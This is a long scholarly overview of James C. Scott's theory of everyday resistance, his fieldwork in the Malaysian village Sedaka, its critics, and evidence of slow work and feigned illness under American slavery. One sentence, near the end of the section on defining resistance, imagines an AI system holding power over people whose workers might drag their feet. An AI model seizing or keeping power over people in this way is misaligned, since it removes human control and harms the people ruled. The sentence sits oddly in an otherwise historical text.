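# Everyday resistance and hidden transcripts among subordinated workers

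## What everyday resistance is

Everyday resistance consists of small, disguised acts by which subordinates try to reduce or refuse a stronger party's claims on them, or to advance their own. The political scientist James C. Scott introduced the concept in 1985 in a book about Malaysian rice farmers, and he also applied it to slaves, serfs, conscripts and factory workers. Most of these acts are mundane, such as a servant working badly, a soldier deserting, or a farmer paying tax in damp rice.

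One of Scott's examples comes from the anthropologist Edward Harper, who wrote in 1968 about lifelong indentured servants in India. A discontented servant worked carelessly, feigned illness, or seemed unable to understand the job. His master could cut off small extras, but had to keep feeding him or lose his investment. The masters, who belonged to the Havik caste, took this behaviour as confirmation of what they already believed about the character of low-caste people. Harper saw it as passive resistance that was nearly unbeatable so long as the servant never turned it into open defiance. Scott, in *Weapons of the Weak* (1985), agrees with Harper. But the behaviour alone can't show which interpretation is right, because a lazy servant and a resisting one do the same careless work, and the resisting one is safer if his master thinks he is lazy.

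Scott's list of such acts includes foot-dragging (working more slowly or less carefully than one could, without openly refusing), feigned ignorance, and false compliance, which means appearing to obey an order without doing what it really requires. It also includes pilfering, smuggling, poaching, desertion, slander, sabotage, arson and even secret murder. People's choice among these acts depends partly on how the stronger party extracts what it claims from them. Workers on an hourly wage can slow down without losing pay, but those on piece rates cannot. Silk and cotton weavers in nineteenth-century Germany, who were paid by the piece, therefore delivered underweight cloth, did defective work and stole materials.

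### Scott's definition

Scott's *Everyday Forms of Resistance* (1989) defines peasant resistance as any act by members of the class "intended either to mitigate or to deny claims" that the classes above make on it, or to advance its own claims against them. Landlords, moneylenders, owners of machinery or the state may claim rent, taxes or deference, while peasants claim work, land, charity and respect.

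An act can count as everyday resistance even if one person does it alone. Scott adds that some cooperation is usually involved, since even a slave who pilfers alone needs the other slaves to keep quiet.

Resistance depends on intent, so an act that backfires still counts if the person meant it to lighten or refuse a claim. A fall in output that nobody intended does not count, however much the master loses. The wider term "friction" covers any loss of speed, quality or material that arises because people carry out the work, whether or not they mean to cause it.

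The definition also includes symbolic acts such as gossip, slander, refusing a demeaning label and withdrawing deference, because deference is one of the things higher classes demand.

A selfish act can still count as everyday resistance, depending on whom it harms. Scott excludes the poor peasant who ploughs a few furrows into another poor peasant's field, because he is taking from his neighbour. Landowners can count as resisters when they disperse their titles, bribe officials or change crops to escape a land reform. They are doing to the state roughly what their tenants do to them, although Scott grants that landowners usually have lawyers and lobbying to fall back on.

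### Quiet acts and their open counterparts

Scott shows what is "everyday" about these acts by pairing each one with an open act that has much the same aim. Squatters move onto plantation or state land in small groups, often at night, while land invaders occupy it publicly as a crowd. Both want to use the land, but the squatters settle for using it in fact, while the invaders want formal recognition that it is theirs. A deserter and a mutineer may both want a war to end, but the deserter slips away and the mutineer tries to remove the officers. Pilferers and rioters both move grain from a full store to hungry people, but only the rioters do it as an open challenge.

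Quiet and open resistance differ largely in how much notice they attract and how much risk they carry. Suppose two tenants owe the same amount of rent, but one has simply not paid while the other has declared that he will not pay because the land is his by right. The landlord is short by the same amount in each case, but the silent tenant can still back down and deny that he meant anything by it. Scott therefore thinks the choice between quiet and open acts is often tactical. Where occupying land openly becomes comparatively safe, he expects something closer to a land invasion.

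Quiet resistance is not always milder than open resistance. Scott points out that mass desertion is, in a sense, more radical for an army than a change of officers. But quiet resistance leaves the rule itself unchallenged. A poacher may bow to the squire in the morning precisely because he took the squire's rabbits the night before, and onlookers see only his deference.

Scott contrasts the poacher with anti-clerical supporters of the Republic in the Spanish Civil War, who dug up the remains of priests, bishops and nuns and laid them out on the church steps. Nobody gained any property by it. In The Conversation's interview *When the revolution becomes the state it becomes my enemy again*, he called this the opposite of infrapolitics, his word for political struggle kept below the authorities' notice.

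### Public and hidden transcripts

Two more of Scott's terms describe how people keep a struggle at that level. The public transcript is what subordinates and rulers say and do in each other's presence. The hidden transcript is what a group says and does where the other side can't see or hear it. Scott quotes a plantation labourer in Sumatra whom the anthropologist Ann Laura Stoler recorded. The labourer told the youngsters to work while the boss was around, relax when he left, and always look busy for the inspectors. Looking busy is part of the public transcript, while his advice is part of the hidden one.

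Scott explains the word infrapolitics in *The Infrapolitics of Subordinate Groups*, a chapter of his 1990 book *Domination and the Arts of Resistance*. "Infra" recalls infrared light, which lies beyond the visible end of the spectrum. It also recalls infrastructure, because open politics depends on a great deal of quiet practice and talk, much as commerce depends on transport, banks and contract law. Subordinates back up this talk with some pressure on each other. Rulers can rarely listen in on the hidden transcript, but subordinates can see how their peers behave in public, so someone who ingratiates himself with the boss has to answer to them for it afterwards, as when prisoners beat informers.

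In the 1989 article Scott matches three forms of domination with the disguised replies that he associates with each.

| Form of domination | Disguised reply | Scott's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Material: appropriation of grain, taxes or labour | Everyday resistance; direct opposition by people in disguise | Poaching, squatting, desertion, evasion, foot-dragging; masked seizures, carnival |
| Denial of status: humiliation, loss of privileges, assaults on dignity | A hidden transcript of anger and a discourse of dignity | Rituals of aggression, tales of revenge, social space beyond the rulers' control |
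| Ideological: rulers' justifications for slavery, serfdom, caste or privilege | A dissident subculture | Millennial religion, the "hush arbors" where slaves worshipped in secret, myths of bandits and class heroes |

Scott offers this as a line of inquiry, not a theory, and the rows overlap. The table uses "everyday resistance" only for the material row, although his definition also includes gossip and slander. Appropriation, the taking of labour, crops, rent or taxes by a stronger party, is rarely only material. Scott says that every public act of appropriation is also a ritual of subordination.

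People who resist can disguise either themselves or their message. In the Captain Swing disturbances of the 1830s, farm labourers came at night with torches and openly demanded the destruction of threshing machines, but concealed who they were. A trickster tale such as Brer Rabbit disguises the message instead. Everyone knows who is telling the story, but no master can prove what the rabbit stands for. Arsonists in eighteenth-century France did something in between when they warned a rich farmer that a red cock would wake him, meaning a fire.

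The hidden transcript also bears on an older argument about why oppressed people so often stay quiet. The Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci held that elites can use their hold on religion, education and the media to get subordinates to accept their rule as just or unavoidable, which he called hegemony. Scott answers that one cannot tell consent from fear by watching people in front of their masters. Tenants who use a respectful word for sharecropping when the landlord is there and a mocking one when he is not probably do not accept his account of it. American Anthropologist's *From the Archives* likewise takes the persistence of hidden transcripts as evidence against "false consciousness", the idea that subordinates adopt their rulers' view of the world. It is better evidence against belief in the justice of the arrangement than against belief in its permanence, since a tenant can mock his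 landlord and still think there will always be landlords.

Another objection is that grumbling may take the place of action. Frederick Douglass, who had been a slave, called the slaves' holidays safety valves that carried off explosive feelings. Scott replies that in most of the relevant psychology experiments people stay angry unless they can hurt whoever wronged them, though he admits that the findings are not conclusive. He also notes that many revolts began during carnivals that were supposed to prevent them. Settling the question would require finding out whether rulers who allowed more harmless outlets faced fewer rebellions, other things being equal. Scott says that nobody has shown this historically, but his own position is unproven too. His stronger point is that talk and practice went together. English cottagers who thought the deer were theirs by custom also took deer from the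 forest. He therefore argues that practical resistance depends on the hidden transcript and is not replaced by it.

### Where the idea came from

Scott took up the subject because he was dissatisfied with work on peasant rebellion, including his own. He had come to think that rebellions were rare and that states nearly always crushed them. Even the successful ones tended to leave peasants under a more coercive state than before. The French historian Marc Bloch had already written that the great insurrections were almost always doomed to defeat and massacre, and that the "patient, silent struggles" of rural communities would accomplish more. Scott took the idea of a double life from the Black American sociologist W.E.B. Du Bois, who wrote that such a life, with its double thoughts and double duties, tempts the mind "to pretense or revolt, to hypocrisy or radicalism". He used the British historian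 Eric Hobsbawm's phrase to describe the political aim of most subordinate people, which is to go on "working the system" to their minimum disadvantage.

### The dispute over the word

Hobsbawm did not draw the same conclusion from his phrase as Scott did. Scott counts him, along with Eugene Genovese, a historian of American slavery, among those who see such acts as mere coping, or at best as "prepolitical". As Scott reports their case, the acts are individual, unorganised and self-interested, and do not lead to revolution. They also argue that pilferers and shirkers, by avoiding a fight, accommodate themselves to the system that exploits them. Real resistance, in their view, would be organised and principled, with revolutionary implications.

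Scott argues persuasively that everyday resistance can rely on agreement among neighbours without formal organisation. Large-scale poaching, for example, is hard to imagine where neighbours will give evidence. In one case from the historian E.P. Thompson's work on eighteenth-century England, the prosecution could find nobody within five miles to testify against a blacksmith accused of breaking down a dam.

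Scott accepts that everyday resistance is self-interested but denies that this matters. If domination consists largely of taking people's grain and labour, then the struggle is about keeping some back. He concedes that a handful of poachers means little for relations between classes, but argues that widespread poaching means a good deal. He also argues that the rank and file of revolutions seldom had revolutionary aims, with millennial movements the main exception, so a test that required such aims, as his critics' does, would exclude most revolutionaries too.

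The charge of accommodation is harder to answer, and Scott grants that it has some merit. He replies that danger limits which acts are open to people. More than one peasantry has gone from organised radicalism to petty theft because repression became more effective, even though what the peasants wanted had not changed. Anyone who counts only open defiance as resistance may therefore end up measuring repression. This argument reasonably explains why people accommodate, but it does not show that they are doing anything other than accommodating.

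Intention is a bigger problem for the definition than any of these. People who hide what they do also hide why they do it, so evidence of motive is scarce, especially in written records. Scott infers motive from a settled pattern of evasion, a popular culture that treats the evasion as just, and a form of rule that shuts off most other strategies. This inference is reasonable for a whole population but much weaker for any one servant, since some people in a resisting village avoid work simply because they are tired.

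Scott's own cases do not always meet his definition of resistance. When English law made it a crime to cut turf and gather firewood, cottagers often continued as before, and Scott writes that the state and its law transformed these routines into resistance. But his definition requires that a cottager intend to deny the new claim, which excludes one who only wants a fire. Harper's servants raise the same difficulty, because Harper allowed that they might feign illness or incompetence unconsciously.

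Hollander and Einwohner (2004), in *Conceptualizing Resistance*, reviewed the many uses of the word and found some core elements common to most of them, which Grinnell College's *What is Resistance?* gives as action and opposition. They found disagreement over whether the person must intend resistance and whether others must recognise it. Either can occur without the other. A servant who fakes a fever and gets away with it intends resistance that his master never sees. Another who really has a fever, and whose master calls him a shirker, is accused of resistance he never intended. Scott's definition includes the first servant and excludes the second. Requiring the master to recognise the resistance would be odd when the servant relies on disguise, since the act would count only once it had failed.

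Johansson and Vinthagen (2014), in *Dimensions of Everyday Resistance*, restate a definition from their earlier work based on the form of the act. They define everyday resistance as resistance that people carry out routinely, without formal organisation and without publicly attaching political claims to it. An observer can check those features without knowing people's motives. But the definition presupposes that the act is resistance, so the observer must still consider motive to decide whether it applies.

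How everyday resistance is defined determines what counts as evidence of it. An account book may show that work went slowly, and a song or memoir may show that workers wanted it to, but a single source seldom shows both.

This evidence raises two questions. The first is why such common acts so seldom ended in overthrow, meaning that the rulers lost their power to command rather than merely making a concession. Scott writes that petty acts, repeated many thousands of times, can make "an utter shambles" of a government's policies, but he also warns that they are unlikely to affect exploitation more than marginally. The second question, which Scott did not address, is whether workers who dragged their feet would threaten the control of an AI system that held power over people but still needed them to build, carry and repair things, or would only slow it down.

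## Fieldwork in a Malaysian rice village

Scott spent fourteen months between 1978 and 1980 in a village of about seventy households in Kedah, a state in north-western Malaysia, watching people work and hearing what they said about it afterwards. He gave the village the pseudonym Sedaka. He had never done this kind of research before. He joined in the threshing, lived next door to a poor labourer, and followed four crop seasons.

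Scott used a tape recorder only for formal speeches by outsiders. Otherwise he worked from fragmentary notes made during conversations or just after them, so *Weapons of the Weak* includes only what he could recover of the villagers' words. He spent most of his last two months telling villagers a short version of his analysis and collecting their objections. He had meant to print these as a final chapter, but found he could not write as if he had never heard them, so he worked them into the text instead. The book is probably better for it, though readers can't tell which interpretations came from villagers or which ones they disputed.

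Even simple facts about money were hard to establish. When Scott asked a poor man what he had earned, a richer neighbour would often interrupt to say that it must have been more. Nobody interrupted the rich, but over the next few days poorer villagers would tell Scott privately that a rich man had understated his harvest. Both sides had something to gain, because village custom obliged the well-off to provide their poorer neighbours with work, land and charity, and the obligation grew with the gap between them. Scott checked the claims against land records, other employers' accounts and his own observations, and found that the disputed figures were seldom more than 10 percent above or below an average.

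Scott also reviewed his notes to see how many people held the views he attributed to each side. As many as 11 of the 37 poorest households did not clearly share the general view of the poor, though seven of those were silent or reserved and did not disagree. Four of the 15 wealthiest households departed from the general view of the rich. Scott's statements about what "the poor" thought therefore refer to roughly seven in ten poor households.

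### Double-cropping and the combine-harvester

The village lay in the area of the Muda irrigation scheme, and in 1972 its farmers began growing two rice crops a year instead of one. At first they paid people to plant and harvest the second crop by hand. Combine-harvesters arrived in 1976 and, according to Scott, removed two-thirds of the wage work open to smallholders and landless labourers.

Landlords changed their terms as well. Tenants had paid rent after the harvest and could plead for a reduction if the crop was bad, but landlords now began to demand a fixed sum before planting. Some took their land back to farm it themselves with hired machines, or leased it to wealthy commercial operators. Some farmers also began to scatter seed directly on the field, which eliminated the work of transplanting seedlings.

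All this hurt the poor badly but produced no riots in Sedaka. Scott gives several reasons. Landlords changed their terms one tenant at a time, so only a few people were in trouble at once. A small minority of the poor held back because they had rich relatives or depended on a particular landlord or employer. Some small farmers hired the combines themselves, and people who could not make a living could look for work in the cities. Villagers also feared the police and had to earn something every day.

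Scott adds that the large farmers made their new profits mostly by doing without the poor, and much less by exploiting them more. A factory worker who had recently lost his job told him that the only thing worse than being exploited was not being exploited. A farmer who pays people to cut his rice has to settle a rate with them every season, and they can argue, delay or work badly. Once he hires a machine, he no longer needs their labor, so they can't put pressure on him by withholding it.

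### The attempt to stop the machines

The combine was the most sudden of these changes, and villagers resisted it more actively than any other. Sabotage began with the first field trials, near the town of Jitra in 1970. People threw the machines' batteries into irrigation ditches, smashed carburettors, and put sand and mud in the fuel tanks. They took nothing to sell, which suggests they wanted to stop the machines.

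The attacks spread after 1976. A villager told Scott about one near Tokai, a few miles from Sedaka, where a group of poor people asked a night watchman whose combine he was guarding, ordered him to climb down, poured kerosene over the engine and set it on fire. Police arrested two young men the next day and soon released them for lack of evidence. Nobody could recall an attack in Sedaka, or would admit to one. By 1979 officials had issued public warnings, owners guarded their machines more closely, and the sabotage had almost stopped.

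In Sedaka, women made the main effort to resist the combine harvester. They worked in groups of six to nine, transplanting a farmer's seedlings and later reaping the same field. The combine took over the reaping, which had provided roughly half their seasonal earnings, but farmers still needed the women to transplant. Three of the village's five groups therefore let it be known through go-betweens that they would be reluctant to plant for anyone who had hired the machine.

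None of the women refused outright. When planting began for the irrigated season of 1977, they told the farmers who had used the combine that they were busy and could not get to their fields yet. Only a dozen or so farmers had used it, so the women had enough other work to make this believable. Meanwhile, the seedlings in those farmers' nursery beds were getting too old to plant. After more than two weeks, six of the farmers, who together cultivated nearly 100 relong (about 70 acres), let it be known that they were arranging for outside labour. The boycott collapsed at once, and the women sent word that they would plant within days. Three of the farmers cancelled their outside workers. The other three brought them in anyway, and one of these arranged for a gang from Thailand.

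Because the women had delayed rather than refused, they could back down more easily. But a boycott that nobody admits to is also hard to extend to other villages. Sedaka's transplanters sometimes travelled up to thirty miles for work, and Scott found that they had been breaking other villages' boycotts without knowing it. On one such job, a local woman told Rosni, who led one of the three groups, that the farmer could not get his own villagers to plant for him because he had used the combine. Rosni said that she was sick at heart, but the work was nearly finished.

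People in Sedaka spoke with something close to awe of Permatang Buluh, a village twelve miles to the north that had supposedly kept the combines out. When Scott visited, his companion's uncle, who had a fairly large farm, said the boycott there had failed and most farmers now used the machines. A small tenant whom Scott met alone in the fields said the poor had kept the combines out for three seasons, until 1978, and hinted that they had done it with the threat of machetes. The two accounts are compatible, so the most admired success in the district was a delay of three seasons, and it seems to have required a threat of open violence. The combines stayed throughout the region, though Scott thinks the resistance slowed their spread somewhat.

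### Wages, rents and stolen rice

Refusing work got better results when a farmer had no time to replace the people who refused, and threshing is the clearest case. Farmers paid threshers 2 Malaysian dollars (M$2) for each sack they filled by beating sheaves of cut rice against a tub. Two or three strokes knocked off 80 to 90 percent of the grain, and getting most of the rest could take six or seven. A man who stopped early could fill ten sacks in a day and earn M$20, while a careful man earned M$10 or M$12. He also left grain on the stalks for his wife and daughters to glean. Farmers knew this, and many supervised the threshers even though they might have saved wages by threshing themselves. Threshers worked more carefully when the farmer was near, because he could decide not to hire them again.

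In 1979 heavy rain flattened the irrigated crop just before the harvest, and farmers had to gather much of it by hand or lose it. On two farms the threshers agreed not to return the next morning, and sent word that they were ill or had urgent work elsewhere. One of the farmers considered bringing in men from his in-laws' village, but they could not come for three days, by which time most of his cut rice would have spoiled. The walkouts helped to establish a minimum rate of M$3 a sack, 50 percent more than the old rate. The threshers' excuses were no more convincing than the transplanters' had been, but this time no outsiders could arrive soon enough and no other threshers in the village would take the work.

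The poor also restrained each other. Almost nobody tried to take a neighbour's tenancy by offering the landlord more rent. In 1975 a man named Samat offered an extra M$20 and got a plot that a woman named Rokiah had been renting. Her family had not spoken to his since, and some villagers thought she was behind an informal boycott of his shop, which she denied. Scott reports that rents in the region were somewhat lower than a purely economic analysis would predict, and he attributes this partly to the villagers' restraint. But the restraint operated mainly within the village, and outsiders could still bid.

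Theft brought in less overall. Scott recorded the rice that people reported stolen during the main season of 1979–80 and estimated a total of 20 to 25 sacks, less than one percent of the village's harvest. But a single sack mattered to a very poor family, because it was worth about M$38, as much as a man earned by threshing nineteen sacks. Most of the victims belonged to the wealthiest third of households, and none of them went to the police. One rich farmer, Haji Kadir, saw a man take a sack from a neighbour's field at night and did not tell the neighbour, because the thief had seen him too.

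Scott twice heard poor men joke that stolen rice was a charitable gift you take for yourself. Farmers traditionally gave some grain to the poor after the harvest, and the amount stolen was more than half of what they still gave. The joke suggests that some of the poor thought they were owed the rice, but Scott acknowledges that it can't show what any particular thief believed. The combine harvester also reduced the opportunity for theft, because a farmer who used one could harvest and store his whole crop in a day instead of leaving sacks in the field overnight.

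The poor risked little by gossiping. They called rich men stingy and gave them rude nicknames, and those who didn't depend on the rich avoided them or showed them minimal respect. This had some effect while farmers needed their neighbours' labour and goodwill, but Scott compares it to an outmoded weapon, because a farmer with a hired machine could increasingly ignore what labourers thought of him. Deference still brought material benefits. Hamzah, the labourer who lived next door to Scott, listed what his good manners had earned him, including scarce jobs, up to M$60 of credit at a shop, and twenty measures of rice when he was too sick to work. His less tactful brother had received five or six. Hamzah also told Scott that he was angry in his heart when Haji Kadir underpaid him, but that he might need to ask him for work again.

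### The Islamic tithe

Villagers resisted the state much more successfully. Muslim rice farmers owed a tenth of their gross harvest as a religious tithe, the zakat, which was supposed to pay for charity and education. Until 1960 they gave it locally and voluntarily. The provincial authorities then took over collection and required farmers to register their acreage and yields.

Some farmers avoided the tithe by never registering. Others declared less land or a smaller crop than they had, and some delivered less than even their false declarations required. They handed over the worst of the harvest, which was damp, sprouting, or mixed with straw and stones. In a local sample that he considered probably representative, Scott found that the state received less than one-fifth of what the law required. A farmer who harvested 100 sacks owed 10 but delivered fewer than two on average. Nobody rioted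 or petitioned against the tithe, and it remained law.

The government could have collected more grain by hiring more staff, raising the penalties and prosecuting thousands of farmers, though Scott doubts that the extra grain would have covered the expense. It held back mainly because the ruling party, UMNO, was competing for Muslim voters with PAS, an Islamic opposition party, and thought it too risky to alienate so many rural supporters. Evasion became harder to reverse over time, because people came to regard it as normal and any later government would have had to confront all of them at once.

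Farmers who protested openly had no such protection. In January 1980 about 10,000 people gathered in the state capital to demand a higher price for rice and the end of a scheme that withheld part of their payment. Police arrested more than ninety of them on the spot, and the authorities blamed PAS and kept making arrests for weeks. The government was willing to arrest rural demonstrators even though it needed rural votes. It could tolerate tithe evasion partly because nobody had forced it to respond in public.

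The tithe also united people whom the combine harvester had divided, because rich and poor farmers both owed it and nearly everyone thought it unfair. Landlords who did not farm, businessmen and growers of other crops paid nothing, and none of the grain came back to the village for poor relief. Large farmers had brought in other women to transplant rice, but the state could not bring in other people to pay the tithe in the farmers' place.

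Scott's article *Resistance without Protest and without Organization* compares the Malay case with French peasants' opposition to the Catholic tithe. The French peasants evaded the tithe for more than three centuries and kept it bearable, but it was abolished only after the Revolution. In both countries, quiet evasion greatly reduced what peasants paid but did not remove the authority that claimed it.

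### Just, or only unavoidable

Scott argues that the poor in Sedaka could think an arrangement unavoidable without thinking it just, so their politeness need not mean that they had accepted their place, as someone who believes in hegemony might conclude. A farmer can't prevent a drought, but that doesn't mean he thinks it's fair. Similarly, when the poor said that it made no difference whether they protested about the combines, they were accurately describing what had happened when they tried.

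Scott tested this with land reform. Smallholders never brought it up, because neither political party had proposed it and the smallholders were busy trying to keep their tenancies. When Scott raised it, they were almost uniformly enthusiastic, and often suggested that ten relong was enough for a well-off family. Their silence had not meant that they approved of how land was distributed. Scott makes the same point about French peasants in 1788, who would hardly have been talking about the country houses they sacked a year later, even if they had already made up their minds about the aristocracy.

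Scott concedes that power shapes what people think is realistic, and that resignation can keep people obedient from day to day as effectively as belief in the arrangement does. The distinction hardly matters to a landlord collecting this year's rent, but it becomes important if circumstances change. People who were merely resigned may act as soon as they see a chance, while people who believed in the arrangement would first have to change their minds.

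In *Domination and the Arts of Resistance* (1990), Scott extended the argument to slaves, serfs and India's untouchable castes. He distinguished a "thick" theory of false consciousness, in which subordinates believe in the values that justify their position, from a "thin" one, in which they believe only that their position is natural and inevitable. He rejected the thick theory for nearly all such groups. He found the thin one more plausible but still overstated, since people who had never known another kind of society could imagine their own reversed, with the lords serving the serfs, or a world with no lords. Subordinates could also use professions of loyalty to justify resistance. Russian peasants who defied officials sometimes claimed that they were carrying out the tsar's true wishes.

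He allowed two exceptions. People may accept their subordination if they expect to hold power themselves one day, as the young do where authority comes with age. They may also accept it if rulers isolate them and watch them so closely that they have nowhere to talk. In the earlier book he had noted that even in the Nazi concentration camps, according to the sociologist Barrington Moore, only some inmates came to accept their guards' moral authority.

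### Four critics

In *Everyday metaphors of power* (1990), the political theorist Timothy Mitchell objected that Scott's argument relies on a view of power as something that either forces people's bodies or persuades their minds. On that view, a peasant who obeys without being persuaded appears to have kept his mind free. But power may also shape the terms in which people think and complain. Some evidence from Sedaka supports this. When the poor called a rich man stingy, they appealed to an old duty of generosity, which took for granted that some families would own the land and others would ask them for work. Scott himself says that the two sides shared these values and disagreed about the facts, such as who was rich and who had been generous. Still, the enthusiasm for land reform suggests that people who argued within the old rules could also think beyond them.

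Lila Abu-Lughod, an anthropologist who studied Bedouin women in Egypt, warned in 1990 against romanticising resistance and proposed studying it to learn what kinds of power people live under. She observed that young women who defied their elders by wanting cosmetics and lingerie became more dependent on husbands and on the market. Similarly, poor men in Sedaka who found contract work in the cities had less need to flatter the village rich, but they depended on urban employers instead and lost much of their part in village affairs.

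In a review of Scott's 1990 book, the sociologist Charles Tilly asked why subordinates comply as much as they do, and listed several possible answers. They may be rebelling covertly, as Scott thought. They may also get something in return, become entangled in the system while pursuing other goals, fail to see where their interests lie, or expect resistance to do them too much harm. Several of these can be true of the same person, as they were of Hamzah. He resented Haji Kadir, could not risk a quarrel with him, and got rice and credit by staying polite. Scott's evidence makes it hard to believe that Hamzah was deceived about his interests, but it doesn't show that concealed anger explains his conduct better than the rice and credit he received.

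The anthropologist Matthew Gutmann argued in 1993 that Scott gave too much weight to covert resistance and too little to open revolt, and that the two should be studied together. Scott had already called the quiet forms of resistance a bedrock on which other forms may grow, and he never claimed that people use only one kind. But his village study concentrates on quiet acts, and some events in it fit Gutmann's point. People in Permatang Buluh delayed the combines by threatening violence, and four people from Sedaka attended the demonstration of January 1980.

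### What an outsider can know

All of this depends on what the poor said when the rich were not listening, and on whether they meant it. *Everyday forms of resistance in theory and practice*, a later assessment, lists the claim that principled motives do not matter much as one of Scott's main ideas. Giving motives little weight is reasonable when estimating how much grain the state lost, but not when studying hegemony, where the whole dispute is about what people believed.

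Scott does not claim to have heard everything. Villagers were reluctant to tell him about healing and magic, for example, because they expected him to find these superstitious. He also does not claim that people speak completely freely among friends. He says in a note that no setting is entirely free of power and that the poor also adjust their opinions to suit each other, so he is only comparing situations where people are more or less constrained.

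This is a sensible position, but poor villagers could also be under considerable pressure from their friends. They shunned people who undercut their neighbours, left them out of work groups and stopped telling them about jobs. A labourer who privately thought Haji Kadir a fair employer had good reason not to say so in front of Rokiah. The poor also wanted Scott to believe that the rich were very rich, and he says they exaggerated. They therefore had other reasons to pretend even when no rich people were present. Scott quotes E.P. Thompson's warning about eighteenth-century England that neither the bowing nor the cursing should count as the final truth, because the same person could do both as circumstances changed.

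People's stated reasons are easier to believe when they give something up in keeping with them. Farmers told Scott that they evaded the state's tithe because it was unjust, and most of them went on giving grain voluntarily to poor relatives, neighbours, religious teachers and harvest workers. They would hardly have done so if they had only wanted to keep their rice, so Scott had good evidence that they meant what they told him.

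Scott could not often check people's words in this way. A villager named Karim left PAS for UMNO and said frankly that the ruling party could get him government assistance. But two other villagers told Scott that Karim still voted for PAS. Karim had paid his UMNO dues, both parties had some reason to count him as theirs, and he did nothing to clear up the confusion.

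## What slavery's documents and testimony show

Historians of slavery in the United States South can't question the people they study, as Scott could in Sedaka, and they depend heavily on documents that owners, overseers and white travellers wrote. A planter could see that a field hand worked slowly or had broken a hoe, but he had to guess why. Former slaves could better explain their own behaviour, but many of them gave their accounts decades after slavery ended. Historians have therefore argued for about a century over what the slaves' behaviour meant.

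### A century of argument

Ulrich Bonnell Phillips was the early twentieth century's leading authority on slavery. He worked largely from planters' records, and in books of 1918 and 1929 he described slavery as a school for a backward people. Gervase Phillips, in *Slave Resistance in the Antebellum South*, points out that Ulrich Phillips knew of many slaves who had attacked their masters or plotted to. Ulrich Phillips classed these acts as crimes and held that Black people were submissive by race.

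Black historians were already arguing otherwise. Gordon (1928), in *The Struggle of the Negro Slaves for Physical Freedom*, wrote that slaves had been running away almost since slavery began. Runaways made slave property insecure, so slaveholders obtained the Fugitive Slave Law, which roused the abolitionists.

In 1942 Raymond and Alice Bauer published "Day to Day Resistance to Slavery", which gave this line of research its name. They relied partly on accounts by white travellers and a Southern doctor, but used them to argue against the historian U. B. Phillips. Paterson (2008), in *Tool-breaking as day-to-day resistance*, explains that they mainly wanted to refute the idea that Black people had adjusted easily to slavery. They thought slaves were as sullen as anyone would be when trapped in a disagreeable situation. Kenneth Stampp continued the argument in *The Peculiar Institution* (1956),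 where he assumed that slaves were "merely ordinary human beings".

Stanley Elkins replied in *Slavery* (1959) that much of the docility was real. He thought slavery had cut Africans off from their own culture so completely that they came to see themselves as their masters saw them. He had little direct evidence about slaves' personalities and relied on an analogy with Nazi concentration camps. Kneebone (1975) looked for evidence against him in the autobiographies of former slaves.

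Eugene Genovese, whom Scott counted among his opponents, objected in an essay for The New York Review of Books to treating the lower classes as either passive or about to revolt. His *Roll, Jordan, Roll* (1974) used planters' papers and former slaves' testimony, and described theft and bad work at length without concluding that they had weakened slavery. Stephanie Camp's *Closer to Freedom* (2004) drew on similar sources to study enslaved women, who slipped away for short periods and went to secret gatherings at night.

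Phillips, the Bauers and Elkins were largely explaining the same conduct. A man who hoed badly might have been incapable, unwilling or psychologically broken, and, as with Harper's Indian servants, his work alone doesn't show which. The Bauers noted that slaves worked hard when they had a good enough reason, which counts against incapacity. But this doesn't show that the unwilling ones were resisting in Scott's sense, because they may have been merely indifferent.

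### Olmsted, Cartwright and the former slaves

Frederick Law Olmsted, a New York farmer who later became famous for designing parks, travelled through the South in the early 1850s and wrote about it for a New York newspaper. The online archive Documenting the American South has the text of his *A Journey in the Seaboard Slave States* (1856). He recorded conversations with planters in detail and often made clear which stories were secondhand. But he wanted to prove that slave labour was wasteful, so he had a reason to collect examples of bad work. He also held many of the racial prejudices of his time, though he blamed slavery for most of the faults he saw in slaves.

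Samuel Cartwright, a Louisiana physician, invented two diseases to explain slaves' misbehaviour. According to the Jim Crow Museum, he published them in a New Orleans medical journal in May 1851. One was drapetomania, which supposedly made slaves run away. In *Diseases and Peculiarities of the Negro Race*, Cartwright conceded that medical authorities had never heard of it, but said that planters and overseers knew its main symptom well. The other was dysaesthesia aethiopica, which he claimed made people careless, causing them to break tools, cut up crops while hoeing and neglect their work.

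Cartwright's medicine is worthless, but the passages Olmsted copied out also record what other people believed. Cartwright says overseers called the second condition "rascality" because they supposed that slaves did the damage on purpose. He disagreed with the overseers and had no reason to invent their opinion, so he is a fairly good witness that they held it, but his account doesn't establish whether they were right.

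The former slaves' testimony has different weaknesses. Ophelia Settle Egypt, a Black sociologist, interviewed more than a hundred of them in 1929–30, mostly in Tennessee and Kentucky. The oldest had spent forty-six years in slavery, and the youngest was eight when the Civil War ended. Egypt granted in *Unruly Slaves (Fighters for Freedom)* that such memories are highly subjective. Later in the 1930s, the Federal Writers' Project interviewed many more former slaves. Most of its interviewers were white, which gave elderly Black people in the segregated South good reason to be careful about what they said.

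### Slow work

T. R. Griscom, who had managed large farms with slave labour in Virginia, told Olmsted that he had once measured a wheat harvest and found that each hand brought in a quarter of an acre a day. Olmsted compared this with his own estimate that a fair gang in New York would harvest about two acres a man, in a heavier crop. A Virginia planter who heard the comparison answered that Griscom's men could not have been properly driven, and nobody in the conversation doubted that the slaves could have worked faster.

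Another planter told Olmsted how he had found this out. Soon after taking over his plantation, he sent a man to cut wood, and the man told him that the usual task was a cord a day. The planter demanded two. The man protested that nobody could cut that much, and the planter threatened him with two hundred lashes if he failed. The man cut the two cords, and the planter claimed that his slaves had never cut less since, while his neighbours still got one.

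If this is true, slaves across the neighbourhood were keeping to a limit well below what they could do, and the man lied to his new master to protect it. But the planter was boasting about his management. His story also shows only what people could do when he threatened to flog them, and one cord may have been closer to what a person could keep up for years.

In Petersburg, a Northerner remarked to a builder that the slaves carrying his bricks were climbing the ladder about as slowly as they could without stopping. The builder started to scold them but gave up, because they would only go more slowly once he looked away. He said they had no reason to care how long the masons waited, and that in their place he would have moved more slowly than they did. The builder was also guessing at their motives, but his explanation did not rely on race or disease.

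Olmsted saw a clearer sign of intent on a rice plantation, where some men had orders to fill the holes that alligators and crayfish had made in an important embankment. With no driver watching, they patched over the outside so that the job looked finished. Carelessness does not explain the effort they put into this disguise, which shows that they knew what the order required and chose to fake it.

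### Illness and ignorance

Olmsted learned that at least one field hand was off sick on every plantation he asked about with twenty or more people at work. The owner or overseer nearly always suspected a sham, though one sick person in twenty is hardly suspicious. Olmsted thought that slaves who really were ill also exaggerated their pains because they feared nobody would believe them, so even an obvious exaggeration didn't prove that a person was well.

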